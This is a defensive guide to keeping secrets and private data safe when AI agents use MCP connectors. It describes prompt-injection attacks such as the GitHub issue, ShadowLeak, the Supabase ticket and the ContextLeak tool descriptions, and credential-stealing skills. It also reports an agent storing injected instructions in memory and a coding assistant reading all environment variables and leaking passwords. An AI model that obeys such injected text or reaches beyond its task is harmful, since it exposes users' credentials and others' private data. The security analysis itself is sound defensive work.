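# Protecting secrets and private data when AI agents are connected to outside services

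## Why connecting an agent to services puts secrets and data at risk

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. Each tool is a single operation the model can request, such as sending a message or running a database query. Companies usually give an agent its tools by adding connectors. A connector is a packaged link to one outside service that provides a set of tools and holds access to an account there. Most connectors offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Each connector adds a credential that someone has to protect, and many also add a way for data to leave.

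Use of the protocol has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but traffic has risen too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that in July the directory for the Claude assistant listed over 950 MCP servers, the programs that offer a connector's tools.

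### How an agent calls a tool

In an invented example, a company's support agent has connectors to the team chat, a payment service, a customer database and a code host. An employee asks the agent whether a customer's refund has gone through. The application that runs the agent adds this question to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model at that moment. The context already contains the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far.

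The model cannot contact the payment service directly, so it writes a short structured request that names a tool and the details to look up. The application passes this request to the payment connector, which calls the service with a stored access token. The service returns the refund record, the application adds it to the context, and the model either answers the question or requests another tool. One question can lead to several calls. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a user is preparing for a meeting, and ChatGPT may check the calendar, search Slack and email, and open documents in Google Drive.

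Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this loop, describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model can call them without a person picking each one. It recommends that application developers always let a person refuse a call, but the protocol does not enforce this.

An access token works like a password. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules on authorization, the application's MCP client acts on behalf of the account's owner, using a token issued by an authorization server. Such tokens are usually bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as tokens that any party in possession of them can use without further proof. Some users instead paste in a personal API key, a long-lived code from their account settings. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, a running tally for the analytics company's own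 server, has shown 16.1% of agents signing in with a personal API key and 83.9% through OAuth, the standard procedure for granting a token without handing over a password.

The payment service checks whether the token is valid and what it permits. It cannot check who prompted the call, so it returns the same record whether the request originated with a staff member or with a stranger's text that the model read.

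### Secrets and sensitive data

A secret, or credential, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Sensitive data is information that harms someone if the wrong party gets it, whether or not it grants access. Examples include a salary, a home address and a customer's complaint about an illness. Exfiltration is the transfer of secrets or sensitive data to a party not entitled to them.

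Secrets and private data call for different handling. A company can cancel a leaked token and issue another, although a thief may already have used the old one to reach much more. A private fact, such as someone's salary, can't be replaced after it leaks. Many secrets also have a recognisable format that software can search for, while a sentence about someone's health looks like any other sentence, and the platform that stores it often has no label to mark it as private.

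### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is text that someone places in content the agent reads and that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve it. The system should treat the line as part of the document, but it may follow it as a command.

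This happens because the company's instructions, the user's question and the tool results reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts what comes next. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the same explanation in a statement quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

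Developers wrap each stretch of text in markers that show its role, such as system instruction, user message or tool output, and train the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) calls these role boundaries the intended defence and attributes successful attacks to models mistaking one role for another. It also cites findings that human testers and attacks that adapt to the model succeed at rates approaching 100%, even against models that score almost perfectly on injection benchmarks.

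In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data, so the NCSC thinks the comparison breeds false confidence. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls models "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product fully removes. Where a model calls tools, it advises picturing the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

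Products that detect injections reduce the number that succeed, but Willison is suspicious of them because an advertised 95% catch rate still means that one attempt in twenty works, and an attacker can keep trying.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker who injects an instruction into an agent can steal data only if the agent also has access to private data and can communicate externally. Willison calls these two conditions, together with exposure to untrusted content, the "lethal trifecta."

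Untrusted content is any text or image that an outsider can influence. An inbox counts because anyone can send email to it. The ability to communicate means having an outbound channel, which is any tool, link or request through which information can leave the agent's control. Willison includes requests that load an image and links that the user clicks, because a web address can carry stolen text. If any of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails, though an injected instruction might still do other harm, such as deleting records.

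By June 2025 Willison could list well over a dozen products in which researchers had found such holes, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the models remained as vulnerable to malicious instructions as before. This fix requires one vendor to control the whole product, which isn't the case when a user combines connectors from several companies. New cases have kept appearing. Willison later noted a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which instructions in one-pixel type on a web page led the model to gather credentials and code and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

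### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts code projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. A pull request proposes a change to a project's files. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs, showed how an attacker could use an issue to extract data from private repositories through GitHub's official MCP connector. Their demonstration, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used repositories made for the purpose, so there was no real victim.

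The researchers filed an issue on a public repository that held a Pac-Man game. They wrote, in ordinary English, that the project's author deserved more recognition, and asked for a section about the author with a list of the author's other projects. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces the text. The user then asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. When the connector fetched them, the researchers' text entered the agent's context, which exposed the agent to untrusted content.

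The agent then read the user's private repositories. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it could do so because the connector used the user's own account, which had access to private repositories as well as the public game. A token with a narrower scope (the named permission that limits what a token can do) would have stopped the attack at this step.

Finally, the agent put what it had found in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

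Claude's desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have refused. Invariant Labs says that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It also says that the connector's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. Invariant has an interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring tools for agents, but the demonstration supports it, because the account's owner had the right to make every one of those calls and the connector made them correctly.

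In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets (GitHub, 2025). This closes a common route for stolen tokens, but no credential leaked in this case, and the scan would not have flagged a salary or a plan to emigrate.

### Leaks with other causes

In the GitHub case, an outsider's injected instruction caused the leak, although the user and the connector were both legitimate. Injected instructions can also take effect later. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers emailed instructions to an inbox that an agent could read. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user, where they could influence later sessions.

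A malicious or compromised connector can give an agent instructions through its tool descriptions, without the agent having to read a hostile email. These descriptions go straight into the agent's context, and users seldom see them in full. An attacker can write the instructions in from the start, or an operator can publish a useful, harmless connector and rewrite the description after collecting users. UpGuard (2026), a security company, points out that the protocol allows this change without a new approval. The connector also receives whatever details the model puts into a call, so an attacker can use it to extract data.

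Even honest connectors routinely change, which makes a hostile change hard to notice. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors and saw 931 of them change within six weeks, according to The Next Web. Operators also control a growing amount of text. Since November 2026, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), a connector can supply Claude with "skills", which are written guidance on how to do a job. These skills update with the server, and the user doesn't need to install them.

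An agent, or the software around it, can also give data to the wrong person because it is mistaken about who is asking. For example, someone could write to the invented company's support agent under a customer's name and ask for "my" recent orders, which is an ordinary request except for the false name. The mistake can also happen without a conversation, as it did with Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that it did not check whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the flaw could still be exploited eight releases after Manifold had told Anthropic about it.

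This kind of deception overlaps with prompt injection. An email that claims to pass on the owner's wishes is an example of both. The two still need different defences. An identity check stops an impostor, but not hostile text in a document that a genuine user has asked the agent to summarise.

An agent can expose secrets by accident, without an attacker. In a hypothetical example from UpGuard, a developer asks an agent to remove sensitive data from a project's configuration files. The agent reads a file of credentials and tests them by querying the user database. Before making changes, it saves a backup in a publicly accessible folder. Its permissions allow each step. The support agent could similarly expose data by pasting one customer's record into a chat channel that another customer can read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that applications show users what a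 tool call contains before sending it, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

### Risk belongs to the combination

A company that reviews its connectors one at a time can approve each one and still end up with a dangerous agent. The invented company's four connectors might supply the following.

| Connector | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | Internal conversations | Messages from customers in shared channels | Posts to shared channels |
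| Payment service | Refunds and billing details | Notes that customers attach to payments | Emailed receipts |
| Customer database, read-only | Addresses and order histories | Text of support tickets | None |
| Code host | Private repositories | Issues on public repositories | Public comments and pull requests |

Even the database connector, which looks like the safest of the four because it can only read, can expose data in a session that also includes the team chat. An instruction in a customer's ticket can lead the agent to read other customers' addresses from the database and post them in a shared channel. UpGuard describes a similar case from July 2025. Developers used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to review support tickets while it was connected to their Supabase database through a credential that bypassed the database's row-by-row access rules. An instruction in one ticket led the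 agent to copy access tokens from the database into the ticket's thread, where the person who had filed it could read them.

MCP's separation between connectors does not stop data from passing between them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The application holds the full history and combines the context from all of them. One connector's operator therefore cannot simply look at another's data, but the model has both sets of results in its context and can copy from one into a call to the other.

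The GitHub connector seems to be an exception, since Willison found all three conditions in that single package. But even there, the leak required separate tools to list issues, read private files and open a pull request. A session with only the tool for listing issues would have exposed the agent to the same hostile text but given it nothing private to publish. A company has to judge all the tools available in a session, along with anything the agent remembers from earlier sessions, because the risk comes from what the tools can do together.

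## Listing and vetting connectors

To judge a whole session, a company needs a list of everything its agent can reach. The list should start with what is already switched on, which may include connectors nobody asked for. On ChatGPT's Business plan, apps (OpenAI's name for connectors) are on by default, while on the Enterprise plan an administrator has to enable each one, according to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*. PromptArmor sells connector risk assessments, so it benefits if vetting looks like a large job, but anyone with a connector's documentation can repeat its method without a special product.

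### Three questions for each connector

In this method, the reviewer asks three questions about each connector, based on Willison's three conditions: what private data can it read, what can outsiders write into the places it reads from, and what can it send out or change? The last question also covers damage that doesn't involve a leak, such as deleting a file. For leaks, the reviewer only needs to know whether someone outside the company could see what the connector sends or changes.

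PromptArmor answered these questions for nine common workplace connectors, and all nine had entries under every question. Some outside text comes from places a reviewer could easily miss. In Slack, it can arrive through channels shared with other organisations or messages from third-party apps. On GitHub, outsiders can write commit messages and README files as well as issues. Anyone who sends a calendar invitation chooses its title and description, and a form on a public website can create records in a sales database.

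Tool names are a poor guide to what a connector can do. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the payment company's documentation for its own connector, lists one general tool for reading and one for writing, each covering dozens of operations. The reading tool can list customers, charges and disputes. The writing tool can create invoices and payment links. It can also create a webhook endpoint, a web address that Stripe notifies when something happens in the account. If an injected instruction led the agent to register an attacker's address, Stripe could keep sending payment details there after the conversation ended. Stripe marks refunds and money transfers as needing human confirmation, but not the creation of a webhook endpoint. It advises users to turn on approval for tool calls and to be careful when combining its connector with others.

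PromptArmor describes how two reasonable connectors can leak data when an agent has both. One lets the agent read Confluence, where a company keeps its internal wiki. The other lets it read and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk, a help-desk service. A customer files a ticket containing an injected instruction, and the agent follows it, looking up a confidential wiki article and posting it as the reply. The agent needs both connectors to leak the article, one to read it and the other to send it to the customer.

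A much larger survey, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), covered 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers and found only two servers that could each bring in outside text, read private data and send text out. A language model picked candidates from the tool descriptions, the researchers ran them in the programming tool Cursor, and three people checked the results. The researchers confirmed at least one of the three abilities in 1,062 tools, spread over 370 servers.

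The difference from PromptArmor's nine out of nine probably comes from the choice of connectors. PromptArmor picked large, multipurpose workplace services, while public directories contain many small, single-purpose servers. Zhao and colleagues also had trouble testing the roughly 30% of servers that required accounts with outside services, so their count may miss some of the connectors that companies use most. A company that uses mainstream workplace connectors will probably find all three conditions in many of them. With smaller connectors, the danger comes mostly from using several together.

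### Abilities built into the application

The inventory also has to include the application's built-in tools, such as web search. Web search brings in pages that anyone can write, and each page request goes to a server whose owner can log it. An agent with web search can therefore take in untrusted content and send data out before anyone adds a connector.

Connecting an inbox to an agent that can open web addresses is enough for a leak. The Record describes the ShadowLeak attack, which researchers at the security firm Radware demonstrated against ChatGPT's deep research mode, where the agent searches and reads for a long time before writing a report. The researchers sent the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the day's emails, the agent opened a web address that the attacker controlled and included names and addresses from the inbox in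 the request. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Uploaded files can be private, untrusted or both. A payroll spreadsheet is private. A supplier's contract is untrusted because it contains text an outsider wrote, and it may also be private if it includes confidential prices. Developers can also give an agent a standing collection of files to search, which OpenAI's *Deep research* guide lists as one of several ways to add private data. The collection belongs on the list even though it doesn't use a connector.

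An agent's memory carries details between sessions. An agent that handled a customer's complaint on Monday might still have the customer's name on Tuesday, when its only active connector posts to a public forum.

### Counting the support agent's routes

The invented company's four connectors all hold private data and text that outsiders wrote, and all but the read-only database can send information out.

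A route consists of one untrusted source (a place where an outsider's text enters), one private source (a store of private data) and one outbound channel. One connector can fill more than one of these roles, as GitHub's did in the Pac-Man case. The support agent has 4 untrusted sources, 4 private sources and 3 outbound channels, so it has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 routes. In one route, a customer's note on a payment leads the agent to read addresses in the database and post them in a shared chat channel.

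If the company removes the outbound tools from the payment and code connectors, only the team chat can send anything out, and 16 routes remain. Turning on web search would then add an untrusted source and an outbound channel, raising the total to 40.

| Setup | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Outbound channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four connectors | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Payments and code host cannot send | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
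| As above, with web search on | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| As above, with memory on as well | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| No outbound channel in the session | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The company can also use the multiplication to decide what to remove first. In the original setup, removing one outbound channel closes 16 routes, while removing one untrusted source closes 12. Outbound tools are often easier to give up too, because a support agent has to read what customers write but rarely needs to open a pull request.

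These figures count routes and don't measure how likely a leak is. An agent with 16 routes isn't three times as safe as one with 48, because an attacker needs only one that works, and some work far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, planted an instruction at the start of each, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that leaked most often did so in eight of its ten runs. The only chain that never leaked required the agent to read work plans and then publish them as the name of a music collection. The researchers think it failed because its tools were so unrelated.

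The choice of model makes at least as much difference. Zhao and colleagues tested one chain (fetch a web page, read a local file, send an email) with several models and applications. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the file in 45 of 60 trials, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked it in none of their 75 trials each. However, the attacks used only three fixed wordings, so the zero results are weak evidence that these models would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting the text.

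### Why a read-only connector can leak

The Supabase leak described earlier was a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer has reported a leak through MCP. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) notes that the database connector met all three conditions by itself because it could write as well as read.

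Supabase's read-only mode stops the agent from writing stolen data back to the database. The company still calls prompt injection its main concern in that mode, because text in a database field can lead the agent to read personal data, which another connector can then send out.

Read-only connectors can also leak data through the search queries an agent sends. The model writes each query using whatever is in its context, and if an outside party runs the service, that party receives the query even when the search finds nothing. The support agent's database counts as having no way to send data outside the company only if the company runs both the database and its connector.

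The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this leak with ChatGPT in 2025 and described the test in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. At the time, ChatGPT accepted a custom connector for deep research only if it offered exactly two tools, `search` and `fetch`. Rehberger built a server that met this rule and logged everything it received. He connected it alongside Linear, a service for tracking work tickets, and asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues.

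To make a leak more likely, Rehberger planted instructions in Linear tickets and in his own server's tool description. One of them told ChatGPT to write its queries in the voice of a caveman, which it did. ChatGPT also gathered details of a production service and its credentials from several tickets and sent them to his server in one search query. A forgotten ticket from one of his older experiments also influenced ChatGPT, which began looking for a Slack tool to post a message.

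OpenAI's two-tool rule kept the agent from using custom tools that change or delete data, but it could not keep private data out of the queries. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* still describes both tools as read-only, although `search` sends a string of text to the server. Rehberger found that ChatGPT's built-in search used Bing and Shopify, so those companies could also receive details from a user's connected accounts. He advises against combining a sensitive source, such as an inbox, with a server of unknown origin in the same research task.

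Queries can also give away private facts without injected instructions like Rehberger's. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to move between a fictional company's private documents and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer facts in the private documents. In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company, Lee's Market, then included the figure it had found, 15%, in a search on another subject. Each query looks harmless alone, but an observer who sees all three can guess the growth rate.

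The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Training the model only to answer correctly raised this to 51.8%, partly because the model learned to search more. When training also penalised leaks, the model named the company in far fewer queries and the rate fell to 6.5%. It still solved 58.1% of the tasks, compared with 59.3% when trained for accuracy alone. An instruction to avoid leaks was much less effective, leaving the rate at 25.5%.

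These rates are probably higher than a company would see in normal use. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks, and their observer saw every query, while a real search provider might see only some. But a more capable observer inferred more. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the guessing and the marking on a sample of 100 tasks, the rate for the untrained model was 52.0%. Few companies can retrain the model they use, so the practical response is to list the search provider as a recipient of data and keep the most sensitive connectors out of sessions with web search.

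### Onward recipients

The operator of a connector may pass data on to other companies. Anthropic tells users to review each connector's own privacy policy and data practices before connecting. The review should cover the operator's suppliers, which increasingly include AI companies.

PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 probably send some requests to a second AI service. Zoom's connector, for example, lets an agent search meetings in ordinary language. If the agent includes a customer's name in the search, Zoom may send that name to any of twelve outside suppliers that process data for its AI features. The data may end up in a country that the company's contract doesn't allow, or with a supplier that keeps it or trains models on it. The connector's operator can also switch to a different model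 without telling anyone.

The 189 figure is an estimate. PromptArmor doesn't explain how it judged the tools, and it sells a service that monitors this risk. The problem also looks smaller when counted by tool, since PromptArmor flagged 386 of 7,517, or about 5%. At Box, a file-storage company, it flagged five of 20 tools, including those that answer questions about a document. A company that doesn't want its files to go through Box's AI could block those five and keep the rest. The estimate is good enough to justify asking each operator which tools use another AI service, and which service they use.

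### Tools that collect the context

Some operators may want the data for themselves. A dishonest operator can write a tool description that leads the model to put too much information in the tool's arguments. These are the details the model fills in for each call, such as a customer number or a search phrase.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool, using 800 simulated users, each with a question, a conversation history and a few ordinary tools. The model earned a reward when an agent chose the malicious tool, and a larger one when the arguments it passed to the tool closely matched the user's context. The resulting descriptions contained no obvious command. They presented the tool as a normal part of the work that needed full information to give a correct result.

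The researchers then tried the tools on 200 new simulated users. When the target was the user's question, the agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users and copied the question almost word for word. It chose the tool for 89% of users when the target was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools, though it copied the tool list less completely. That agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, the small model also used in training. The attack also worked on models not used in training, including GPT-5.1, which chose the tool for 67% to 85% of users depending on the target.

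The attack worked less often in a commercial product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases when it had 20 tools to pick from. That is still a high rate for a tool that nobody needed. When Claude Code chose the tool, it passed most of the conversation history to it.

Four detectors that scanned the tool descriptions before installation, one of them made specifically for MCP, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools. The detectors look mainly for injected commands or suspicious wording, but these descriptions read like ordinary documentation. Checking the code would not have helped either, because the code in the test was harmless, and a company usually can't inspect what a remote operator does with the arguments it receives.

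In Jia and colleagues' attack, the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then stopped, so they did not extract results from other tools, such as customer records. Rehberger's server did receive data from another connector, but he had planted instructions in the tickets as well as in his tool description.

A reviewer can still catch some of these tools by comparing each argument with the tool's job. A weather tool needs a place and a date, so a field for the whole conversation is a good reason to reject it. This works less well for tools that do need context, such as one that summarises past conversations. Jia and colleagues point out that strict filtering of arguments would break legitimate tools of this kind. For those, the decision depends on how far the company trusts the operator.

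A directory's approval is only modest evidence that a connector can be trusted. Anthropic tests the tools of "Verified" connectors for quality and compatibility, but says the label "isn't a security audit". It screens "Community" connectors before listing them but does not review them in depth. Connectors of either kind can change after review, so a company that uses them should keep a dated copy of the tool descriptions and arguments it approved.

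## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

A company that approves a connector also has to decide where to keep its credential. With a remote connector, the model normally never receives the credential, because the software around the model adds it to each call. Credentials are harder to protect from agents that can run commands and open files. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a coding agent runs with its user's file permissions and credentials, and nothing checks or blocks the commands the model chooses before they run. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it benefits from the warning, but the description fits any agent that someone starts from their own account without further limits.

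Once a credential is in the context, the model may repeat it in a reply or in code, and the application may keep the conversation long after the task is done. In *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, Kent C. Dodds (2026) advises teams to assume that any key an agent can read will leak. Dodds makes Kody, a product that keeps keys away from agents, but several of the cases below support the advice.

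### Where credentials sit and who can read them

The same key is often stored in several of these places. An environment variable, the third entry in the table, is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

| Location | Who can read a credential there |
|---|---|
| Source code | Anyone with access to the repository, its history or a copy of it |
| Configuration file | The user, any program running as that user, and an agent that can open files |
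| Environment variable | The program that receives it and, usually, every program it starts |
| Tool argument | The model, the application, the connector's operator and anyone who can read their logs |
| Program output | The model, if the application adds the output to its context, and anyone who can read the logs |
| Chat history | The user, the AI provider, its suppliers, and colleagues who share the conversation |
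| Agent memory | The model in later sessions and anyone who can open the stored memory |
| Connector provider's store | The provider, some of its staff, and anyone who breaks in |

The security company GitGuardian was able to count these copies after an attack called Shai-Hulud 2. The attackers had tampered with packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, to collect secrets from any computer that installed them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers data from 6,943 of those machines, most of them build servers. The machines held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build outputs and tool caches. A developer who deletes a key from one file may therefore leave about seven copies for an agent to find.

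Secrets now also leak through the configuration files for connectors. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may have worked too, because GitGuardian can't automatically test keys for many services. It partly blames official setup guides, which often show the key inside the configuration file or in the command that starts the connector. Developers copy the example, fill in a real key and upload the file with the rest of the project.

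Approving a command can also expose a secret. When Claude Code asks to run a new command, the user can choose to allow it permanently. According to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, Claude Code then writes the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The user may later publish the folder without checking that file.

The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). More than a thousand of them were outside the current version of Claude Code's local settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) places these in older versions of projects, settings files that teams share, and saved chat transcripts. Deleting the local settings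 file from the latest version of a project would have left all of these in public view.

According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary installation of Claude Code keeps the user's sign-in session and many connector settings in one file in the home folder. It also automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the last five versions, so a key deleted from the settings can remain in a backup. The documentation's example settings stop the agent from reading `.env` files, where developers commonly keep environment variables, and a folder of secrets. A team can copy these rules in a few minutes, but they protect only the files listed in them.

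Some developers put keys in the instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of its work to learn a project's rules. The application puts the key in the model's context along with the rules, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a working password or key in such a file, including keys for OpenAI, Google Gemini and cloud databases.

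People also paste secrets into chats and tickets, often while trying to fix something urgent. In 28% of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. The support agent can search the company's team chat, so it can find the database password if an engineer posted it there during an outage last year.

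Pasting a key into a conversation with the agent also sends it to the AI provider and sometimes to other companies, any of which could expose it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing decoy credentials and unique web addresses. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials, which were for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into providers and that marketplace companies, which run models on behalf of other services, had read customers' prompts without permission.

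### How program output reaches the model

Skills often include scripts as well as written guidance. The scripts usually run on the user's computer and can read the same files and environment variables as the agent. Whatever a script prints normally goes into the model's context, so that the model can see whether it worked.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied how often credentials leak this way. They copied the full catalogue of SkillsMP, an open marketplace, on February 12, 2026, and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. Automated searches of the skills' instructions and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 that seemed to handle credentials in a risky way.

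The researchers ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated environment, using fake credentials that each carried a marker unique to that skill. They ran every skill three times on its ordinary job and three times with hostile text in the material it read, and monitored network traffic, files and printed output for the markers. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427 skills. Three people compared what each of those skills did with its documentation and cleared 907, most often because the skill had sent a credential to a service that needed it.

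That left 520 skills with 1,708 separate issues, or 3.1% of the sample. The researchers attributed 437 of the skills to carelessness and 83 to malice. Carelessness accounted for 1,371 of the issues:

| Careless practice | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in debug messages and other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
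| Passing credentials in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printed output caused 73.5% of the careless issues and 59% of all 1,708 issues. Developers add print statements to check that a login works and forget to remove them. The output does little harm on a developer's own screen, but in an agent, the application captures it and passes it to the model, and anyone who can question the agent can then ask for it. One skill for Google's office software printed both the account's access token and the token used to renew it.

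An attacker still needs a way to get a printed token out of the context, such as an injected instruction and an outbound channel. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials while running normally, but their own test results suggest a lower number for everyday use. Of the skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because they leaked after the researchers added hostile text.

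Other features of the study probably make its count too low. The code analysis followed credentials only within a single function, and only in Python and JavaScript, so it would miss a script that copied a key into another variable before sending it. The sample came from one marketplace and gave a skill with no users the same weight as a popular one. The 3.1% describes what SkillsMP offered, and a company's exposure depends on which skills its staff install.

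In 76.3% of the affected skills, the leak depended on the written instructions and the code together, so reading the code alone would have missed most of the problems. A reviewer who read only the description of one malicious skill would have seen a harmless weather forecast tool and missed the script that read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

Fixing a skill doesn't remove credentials from existing copies. Developers repaired 91.6% of the cases where credentials were written into the skill, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Only cancelling the credentials makes those copies harmless. Chen and colleagues recommend that applications remove anything resembling a credential from printed output before the model sees it, which would also help with unreviewed scripts.

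An agent can also cause this problem by running a command itself. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read every environment variable on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant later reported leaking passwords for production systems and tokens for a human-resources service after repeatedly reading whole configuration files over ten sessions.

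A missing file was enough to cause this leak, and the assistant probably needed only one of the values it read. A single command can list every environment variable, so an agent looking for a file path can also collect the database password. A rule against opening `.env` files wouldn't have helped, because the values were already loaded. The company could have started the assistant with only the variables it needed for the review. A written warning is much weaker protection. This assistant kept making the same mistake, and Udinmwen observes that agents ignore past warnings.

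### Where to keep the payment key

The support agent needs a key for the payment service. The company could leave it in an environment variable, store it in a vault, replace it with short-lived tokens or put it behind a credential broker. The differences are clearest when the agent lists its environment, as the coding assistant did.

If a static key is stored in an environment variable, an agent that prints the variable exposes a working key, which stays valid until someone cancels it. That can take years. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Environment variables also spread beyond the program that needs them. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports finding them in places including logs, copies of a program's memory and packaged software images.

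A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and gives them to programs that can prove their identity. The payment program fetches the key from the vault when needed, so the key is no longer in the environment. The company can also change the key in one place and see a record of each request. However, the program has to hold the real key while using it, and an agent allowed to run the program's fetch command can print the key. The program also needs a credential to open the vault, which a developer may well put in an environment variable.

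A vault can't control what people do with a secret after they read it. In GitGuardian's data, only 4% of incidents involved a secret that appeared both in code and in a collaboration tool. GitGuardian attributes this to teams that use vaults to keep secrets out of their code but still paste them into chat messages, which it believes is common. This is a guess based on the small overlap, but it gives companies that use vaults good reason to search their chat history too.

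Short-lived tokens make leaked copies less useful. An authorization server issues a token that expires after a set time, perhaps an hour, so a thief who finds it in last month's transcript can't use it. To renew access under OAuth, an application can hold a refresh token, a second and usually longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. If the agent can read the refresh token, as it could with the Google skill, the access token's short life offers little protection.

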